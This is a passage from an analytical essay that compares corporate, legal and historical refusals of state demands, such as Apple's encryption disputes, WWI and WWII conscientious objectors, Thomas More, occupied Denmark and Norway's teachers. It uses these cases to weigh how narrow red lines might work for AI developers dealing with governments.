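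Comparing the same organisation in two situations is more informative because fewer things differ. Apple refused to weaken its encryption in both the United States and Britain. The US government relied on a vague law from 1789 and found another way into the phone it wanted to unlock, and Apple gave up nothing in that dispute. In Britain, where Parliament had recently written a law for such orders, Apple withdrew a product. The demands weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the state's legal powers and other means of access mattered more than Apple's resolve or wording, which hardly changed.

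A good alternative for the state can either help or hurt a firm that refuses, though. The FBI's vendor let the government drop a fight with Apple that it might have lost, while Baidu let China do without Google. The difference may be that the FBI wanted one phone's contents, which it could get elsewhere, and China wanted search engines to obey its rules. When a state wants obedience, another supplier only makes it easier to punish the firm that refuses.

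Apple's dispute with the FBI shows that a narrow limit can survive a court order, and Google's weapons pledge shows that a clear, public limit can disappear without any open threat from a state. These cases disprove the claims that such limits always hold or always fail, but they don't show how often either happens.

| Case | Conceded | Refused | Was the limit clear? | State's alternative | Legal protection | Result then | Result later |
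|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and the FBI | Data and advice | Writing software to unlock a phone | Yes | An outside vendor | Promising but untested | FBI dropped the case | Apple refused again in 2020 |
| Apple and the UK | Withdrew an encryption feature | Building a backdoor | Yes | Warrants for data Apple can now read | Undecided | British users lost the feature | Hearing due in first half of 2027 |
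| Google in China | Censored search results | Hiding the censorship; storing Gmail in China | Yes | Baidu | Almost none | Limits held for four years | Google left; China blocked it |
| Google and Maven | Other military work | Weapons and some surveillance | Partly | Palantir and others | Not needed | Google left Maven | Google deleted the pledge in 2025 |
| Lavabit | One user's data, offered late | Keys to all users' traffic | Yes, but late | None as good | Lost on appeal | Gave up the keys, then closed | Reopened in 2017 |
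| Nine law firms | $940 million of free work | Government control over choice of clients | No | Not relevant | Strong but unused | Avoided or ended the orders | Subpoenas in 2026 |
| Four law firms | Nothing substantial | The President's orders | Yes | Not relevant | Strong | Won in 2025 | Appeal heard in May 2026; subpoenas |
| Columbia | $221 million, a monitor, new rules | Government control of hiring, admissions and speech | Partly | Other universities | Strong but unused | Most grants restored | Under a monitor for three years |
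| Harvard | Some changes of its own | Most of the government's demands | Yes | Other universities | Strong | Won in September 2025 | Government appealed and asked for more |

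## What do conscientious objectors and occupied countries show?

The leaders of those companies, law firms and universities risked money and reputation, but hardly ever their lives. Conscripts who refuse to fight, and people living under a foreign army, have had to decide how much to refuse while facing prison or death. A contract with an elected government is very different from a Nazi occupation, but these cases ended long ago, so historians know much more about whom a narrow refusal helped and whom it harmed.

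### Refusing to kill and refusing to serve

Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and let men object on grounds of conscience. Around 20,000 did, according to Hodgson's *Pathologising ‘Refusal’* (2022), but they didn't all refuse the same things.

About 3,400 objectors joined the army without weapons, in the medical corps or the new Non-Combatant Corps. Men Who Said No's *Conscientious Objection in Britain in World War One* explains that men in the Non-Combatant Corps were army privates who did building and cleaning work and moved supplies, but did not load munitions. Others refused to join the army but accepted civilian work. About 1,500 "absolutists" would do nothing to help the war.

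The absolutists had the hardest time. A typical sentence was 112 days with hard labour, starting with 28 days in isolation. The prison then returned the man to the army, which court-martialled him again and sent him back to prison. Some men spent nearly three years in prison for what was really one refusal. More than 5,000 objectors of all kinds went to prison during the war, and over 70 died, nine of them in prison.

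The milder options made the absolutists look unreasonable. According to the Merton Historical Society's *Our Convict Son*, the Prime Minister had encouraged the idea that exemption from combat would satisfy objectors. Many politicians concluded that a man who refused alternative service had rejected a generous offer and couldn't be sincere. Similarly, if one AI developer refuses only two uses, officials can more easily dismiss a rival that refuses five.

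But men who refused more also helped men who refused less. Men Who Said No's *Home Office Scheme* describes how thousands of objectors were filling the prisons, so in August 1916 the government set up a scheme to release those it judged sincere if they agreed to civilian work. By March 1917 it had offered such work to 2,418 men, according to Hansard (1917). A developer with two limits might likewise get better terms if a rival insists on five.

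In the Second World War, the United States offered conscientious objectors civilian work from the start. The numbers come from Civilian Public Service's *Work of National Importance*.

| What the man accepted | Number | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Army service without weapons | 25,000 | Served in the army, often as a medic |
| Civilian work only | Just under 12,000 | Worked unpaid, at first mostly in forestry and soil conservation |
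| Neither | 6,086 | Went to prison |

Nearly three quarters of the prisoners were Jehovah's Witnesses, who claimed exemption as ministers. Men in the civilian camps kept protesting that their work was pointless and gradually won more useful jobs, according to *Conscientious Objectors’ Second World War Protests*.

Desmond Doss, a Seventh-day Adventist, was the most famous of those who served unarmed. He became an army medic but refused to carry a weapon, and officers tried to discharge him as mentally unfit. On Okinawa in 1945, he lowered wounded men down a cliff under fire. The army credited him with saving about 75 lives, and President Truman gave him the Medal of Honor.

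The army lost almost nothing by accepting Doss's limit. The unarmed volunteers equaled about 0.2% of the roughly 12 million men it had drafted, and another soldier could always carry the rifle. For the same reason, Doss's refusal to kill didn't reduce the total killing. A developer with many rivals is in a similar position, since the state can turn to one of them for any use the developer refuses.

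Both kinds of objector influenced later law. In the First World War, 16,500 British men applied for exemption on grounds of conscience, and tribunals granted only 350 (2%) an absolute exemption, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *How were conscientious objectors treated in WW1?*. In 1939 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that trying to force objectors had been a waste of effort. In the Second World War, tribunals gave full exemption to about 5% of some 60,000 objectors.

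In *Girouard v. United States* (1946), the US Supreme Court allowed an Adventist to become a citizen even though he would serve only unarmed. It cited the wartime record of men like him and said that refusing to bear arms wasn't necessarily a sign of disloyalty. But in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the court declined to protect men who objected to the Vietnam War rather than to all wars, partly because officials would struggle to judge such claims fairly. The narrower objection got less protection, and Anthropic's two limits similarly did not prevent its exclusion.

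### Thomas More's silence

In 1534, Henry VIII had Parliament pass a law making his children by Anne Boleyn heirs to the throne, and his subjects had to swear an oath supporting it. Sir Thomas More, his former chancellor, accepted that Parliament could decide who inherited the throne. But the oath covered the whole law, including a preamble that rejected the pope's authority, and More refused to swear it. He would not give his reasons, because doing so might expose him to a more serious charge.

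More described the argument that followed in a letter to his daughter Margaret. He had said that he did not condemn anyone who swore the oath. Archbishop Thomas Cranmer replied that More must then be unsure whether swearing it was wrong, but was certain that he should obey the king. A developer that declines to judge rivals who agreed to "all lawful uses" invites the same reply.

Cranmer also proposed a compromise in which More would swear to the succession but not the preamble. More had conceded the succession, which the law was supposed to secure, but Henry still rejected the compromise because others might ask for the same and people might take it as a criticism of his marriage.

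More's silence delayed his execution by about 15 months. The king could imprison him and take his property for refusing the oath, but could not execute him for it. Parliament then made it treason to deny the king's titles, including his new one as head of the English Church, and More still said nothing that prosecutors could use. He argued at his trial in July 1535 that the law treats silence as consent. The court convicted him largely on the word of the solicitor general, Richard Rich, who claimed More had denied the king's title in a private conversation. More accused Rich of perjury. He explained his views only after the verdict, and the king had him beheaded.

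Everyone could guess what More thought, so his silence annoyed the king almost as much as a speech would have, but it gave his sympathisers no argument to repeat. A developer that keeps quiet about its reasons would have the same problem. Silence might help it in court, since the D.C. Circuit majority used Anthropic's public restrictions against the company. But a silent developer would find it harder to claim, as Anthropic successfully did in California, that the government was punishing its speech.

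More had offered to write down his reasons if the king promised that they wouldn't endanger him. The king's commissioners answered that even a royal licence couldn't protect him from a statute. Emails from modern negotiations can also end up in court, as Amodei's and Michael's did. A developer can protect itself a little better than More could by agreeing with officials at the start that neither side will use what the other says in the talks as evidence.

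### What Denmark refused and what it gave

Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940. Its government gave up fighting within hours, and the Germans let Denmark keep its king, parliament, courts and police. Danish ministers then negotiated with the occupiers for more than three years.

The Danish government began with a large concession in its public language. In July 1940, the new foreign minister, Erik Scavenius, declared that Germany's victories had struck the world with "surprise and admiration", and that Denmark should find its place in a Europe under German leadership. According to *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* (Holbraad, 2017), Scavenius expected Germany to win the war and thought willing cooperation was the best protection against Nazi rule.

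The Danish government had also made clear early on that it would not accept anti-Jewish laws. In Jensen and Jensen's *Denmark and the Holocaust* (2003), Michael Mogensen explains that German diplomats avoided the subject because they feared the government would resign if they pressed it. A resignation would endanger food supplies to Germany, and the diplomats would lose their influence because the army or a Nazi commissioner would take over. The Danish threat to resign was believable, and the Germans had no good substitute for a government that ran the country for them.

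Scavenius's argument for the limit was weaker than the limit itself. According to a report by the German minister in Copenhagen, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Recommendation to Postpone Dealing With Danish Jews*, Scavenius told him in August 1942 that nobody should act against the Jews "at the present time", because Danes would see it as a negation of their ideals, but that this would change as the war neared its end. The minister also wanted to avoid the subject, so he may have shaped the wording. If the report is accurate, Scavenius delayed action with a reason that would no longer have applied if Germany had won.

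Meanwhile, the government conceded a great deal. After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Danish police detained hundreds of communists, many more than the Germans had asked for, including two members of parliament. Parliament made this legal only afterwards, by banning the Communist Party. The government also allowed volunteers to fight for Germany on the Eastern Front, joined Germany's anti-communist pact and condemned sabotage. Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* notes that ministers violated the constitution partly to save as much of it as possible, though they were also getting rid of political opponents.

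Strikes and sabotage spread in the summer of 1943. On 28 August, the Germans demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and assemblies, impose a curfew and punish sabotage with death. The death penalty was one of the few things that even Scavenius had ruled out, according to Tikvah's *Denmark*. The government refused and stopped functioning the next day. Pressure from the population helped force the decision, according to the Royal Danish Library's *The August Uprising 1943*, so we can't be sure that ministers would have refused without the strikes.

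The Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews five weeks later, on the night of 1 October. A German official had leaked the plan, and most families had already left their homes. More than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden. The Germans eventually deported 474, of whom 53 died.

The limit may deserve only part of the credit for this. Østergård, in *Swords, Shields or Collaborators?*, thinks that accommodation delayed the roundup until more people were willing to resist, and that a roundup in November 1942, when the Germans deported Norway's Jews, would probably have ended very differently. Cooperation had also left some useful institutions in Danish hands. Danish police generally refused to help with the roundup, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The coast guard, which Denmark had set up under the cooperation policy to stop people leaving illegally, ignored the refugees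 or helped them leave. But Sweden was also close and willing to take everyone, and many Germans in Denmark had little interest in catching the refugees.

People the limit didn't protect fared much worse. When the government fell, the Germans took over the camp that held the communists, although Danish politicians had promised that this wouldn't happen. According to the Morning Star, some prisoners climbed the fence, but the Germans sent 150 to the Stutthof concentration camp, where 21 died. The arrests were supposed to keep the communists under Danish control, but had gathered them in one place where the Germans could seize them.

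Danish authorities also expelled 21 stateless Jewish refugees to Germany between 1940 and 1943, according to *Rescue, Expulsion, and Collaboration* (2006). Denmark's refusal to pass anti-Jewish laws protected Jews whom the country recognised as its own, but officials still applied ordinary immigration rules to the rest.

### One short refusal in Norway

In February 1942, Norway's pro-Nazi government under Vidkun Quisling declared every teacher a member of a new teachers' organisation and made all children aged 10 to 18 join a youth movement modelled on the Hitler Youth.

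The teachers' secret leaders had already told teachers to resist four demands, according to Sharp's *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*: joining Quisling's party, teaching its propaganda, obeying orders from outside the school authorities, and working with the youth movement. Resistance leaders thought that teachers who accepted the new organisation would have no clear point at which to refuse later.

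They circulated a short statement, which reached one district in a matchbox. Each teacher who signed it declared that he could not educate children along the youth movement's lines and did not regard himself as a member of the organisation. Sharp estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 of Norway's 12,000 teachers copied out the statement, signed it and posted it to the government on 20 February. Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers’ resistance* puts the figure at 12,000 of 14,000.

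The teachers were still willing to teach, and when the government closed the schools for a month, claiming a lack of fuel, many gave lessons in private homes. But they would not accept membership on softer terms. Time quoted a form that assured teachers they need not produce propaganda against their consciences, but had them agree that "I may be regarded as a member". The form resembles the "as appropriate" clause that the Pentagon offered Anthropic, because it did not challenge the signer's scruples but still gave the government what it wanted on paper.

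Police arrested about 1,000 male teachers in March. Guards at one camp fed the 687 men there very little and made them crawl through deep snow, but only 32 gave in. The Germans then shipped about 650 to Kirkenes, in the Arctic, to unload military supplies. One man died while working there, and two others each lost an eye.

The teachers still in the classrooms kept refusing, despite rumours that the Germans would shoot some of the prisoners. In late April the government issued a long circular that in effect abandoned the organisation. In May, Quisling shouted at the staff of one school that they had "destroyed everything for me". All the surviving prisoners from Kirkenes were home by late November. About 150 sick men had signed a declaration before leaving, and the others had signed nothing.

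The short statement let thousands of people with different politics refuse the same thing. Arresting 1,000 of them still left most at work, and the government couldn't replace them all without closing the schools. They could also better afford to refuse because other people helped. Prisoners' families received the equivalent of the prisoners' salaries, and many teachers had already been giving 2% of their income to fund resistance.

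Each teacher also needed to know that the others would act. One in the mountains was so nervous that he telephoned Haakon Holmboe, the district's protest organiser, to check that everyone else was really posting the letter, even though the line was probably tapped. AI developers have the same problem if they would keep a limit only when their rivals do, and antitrust law makes it risky for them, too, to call and check.

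Sharp wrote for a pacifist newspaper and relied heavily on Holmboe, so he may have given the protest too much credit. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Allowed to Resume Work* (1942) attributed the prisoners' release to the German army, which feared unrest if the Allies invaded. Holmboe himself doubted that the teachers could have won if the Allies had not been fighting Germany elsewhere.

### Does refusing a little make the rest respectable?

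Some people object that a narrow refusal is worse than it looks, because the person who refuses one thing helps with everything else and makes the rest appear acceptable. For example, a British conscientious objector who moved supplies freed another man to fight.

Officials who stayed in their posts under the Nazis often said they had chosen the lesser evil, since someone worse would have replaced them. Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, attacked this defence in her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), writing that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thought governments use the argument deliberately, to get people to accept one bad measure after another until they no longer notice how bad the measures are.

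Arendt's argument fits the arrest of the Danish communists well. Ministers began by giving the Germans what they asked for and ended up giving more. But in her 1963 book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Europe's Jews, she praised Denmark's stubborn refusal to treat its Jews as the Nazis wanted. The government that defended this limit was choosing the kind of lesser evil she distrusted.

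The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people should usually be willing to compromise, even at the expense of justice, but should never make a "rotten" compromise. He defined this as an agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the US Constitution's acceptance of slavery.

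Margalit's rule has the same form as a narrow red lines strategy. Under it, a developer could sell to an elected government that sometimes behaves badly, but could not help run a system for persecuting a minority, even if the contract had two excellent limits on other uses. A developer can use the rule to decide what belongs on its list of red lines. Denmark's case is harder to judge, because its exports supported an inhuman regime but its government was negotiating under military occupation.

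The main reply to the critics is that total refusal may protect no one. If the Danish government had resigned in 1940, the Germans would probably have ruled directly, as they did in the Netherlands, where most Jews did not survive. But this comparison exaggerates what Danish policy achieved, because Denmark had neutral Sweden across a narrow strait and the Netherlands had no such neighbour. Norway is a better comparison because it was also next to Sweden, though its Jews had less time and less warning than Denmark's.

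This reply is much less comforting for the people a limit doesn't protect. The communists in the camp had not agreed to suffer for anyone else's safety. A lesser evil is easier to defend when the people who bear its consequences chose it or would accept it.

Another reply is that a supplier the state can easily replace contributes very little. In the ten-demand example, a developer with two limits adds only 10 to what the state could get elsewhere. But every supplier can say this about itself, and together they provide everything. Danish Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen made a similar point in a 2003 speech condemning the wartime government, when he said that Hitler would probably have won if everyone had thought like the Danish politicians.

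Nearly all professional historians in Denmark rejected the speech as hindsight, because the wartime government had no Allied support when it made its choices. Østergård also notes that Fogh Rasmussen wanted to build support for sending Danish troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Fogh Rasmussen's point still matters for AI developers because there are few of them. One conscript among 12 million can truthfully say that his choice won't affect the war, but one of four leading suppliers usually can't say the same about its market.

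### What carries over to a company

A state that punishes a rich company can expect less public anger than one that punishes teachers. Punishing Norway's teachers made them heroes and strengthened the resistance, and schoolchildren lined the railway to sing for them. A company can't go to prison for its beliefs, and few people would show that kind of support for its shareholders, though punishment may win it some allies, as it did for Anthropic.

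The company also has less excuse for giving in because the stakes are lower. Danish ministers could say that the alternative was Nazi rule, while a developer's alternative may be slower growth. A developer can also usually leave the market, so it is more responsible for the work it keeps doing. The lesser-evil argument is stronger if the state threatens the company's survival, but even then employees can find other jobs.

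On the other hand, cooperating with an elected government is much easier to justify than cooperating with an occupier. Voters and courts can correct some of an elected government's mistakes, and a developer that supplies it with translation software isn't helping to keep a dictator in power.

The Norwegian teachers' preparations are the easiest part to copy. Developers can write their limits in one or two sentences that every employee can remember, and set money aside for staff who lose income over a refusal. But a developer acting alone lacks the teachers' numbers, and is more like one teacher, whom the government could have dismissed without closing a school.

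A developer should also check whom its limits leave out. Anthropic refused mass surveillance of Americans, while its policy for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis. There are good reasons to treat the two differently, since a government has more power over its own citizens and can use surveillance of them to stay in office. But the limit doesn't protect a foreigner whose messages the model reads, and who can't vote against the government that ordered the surveillance.
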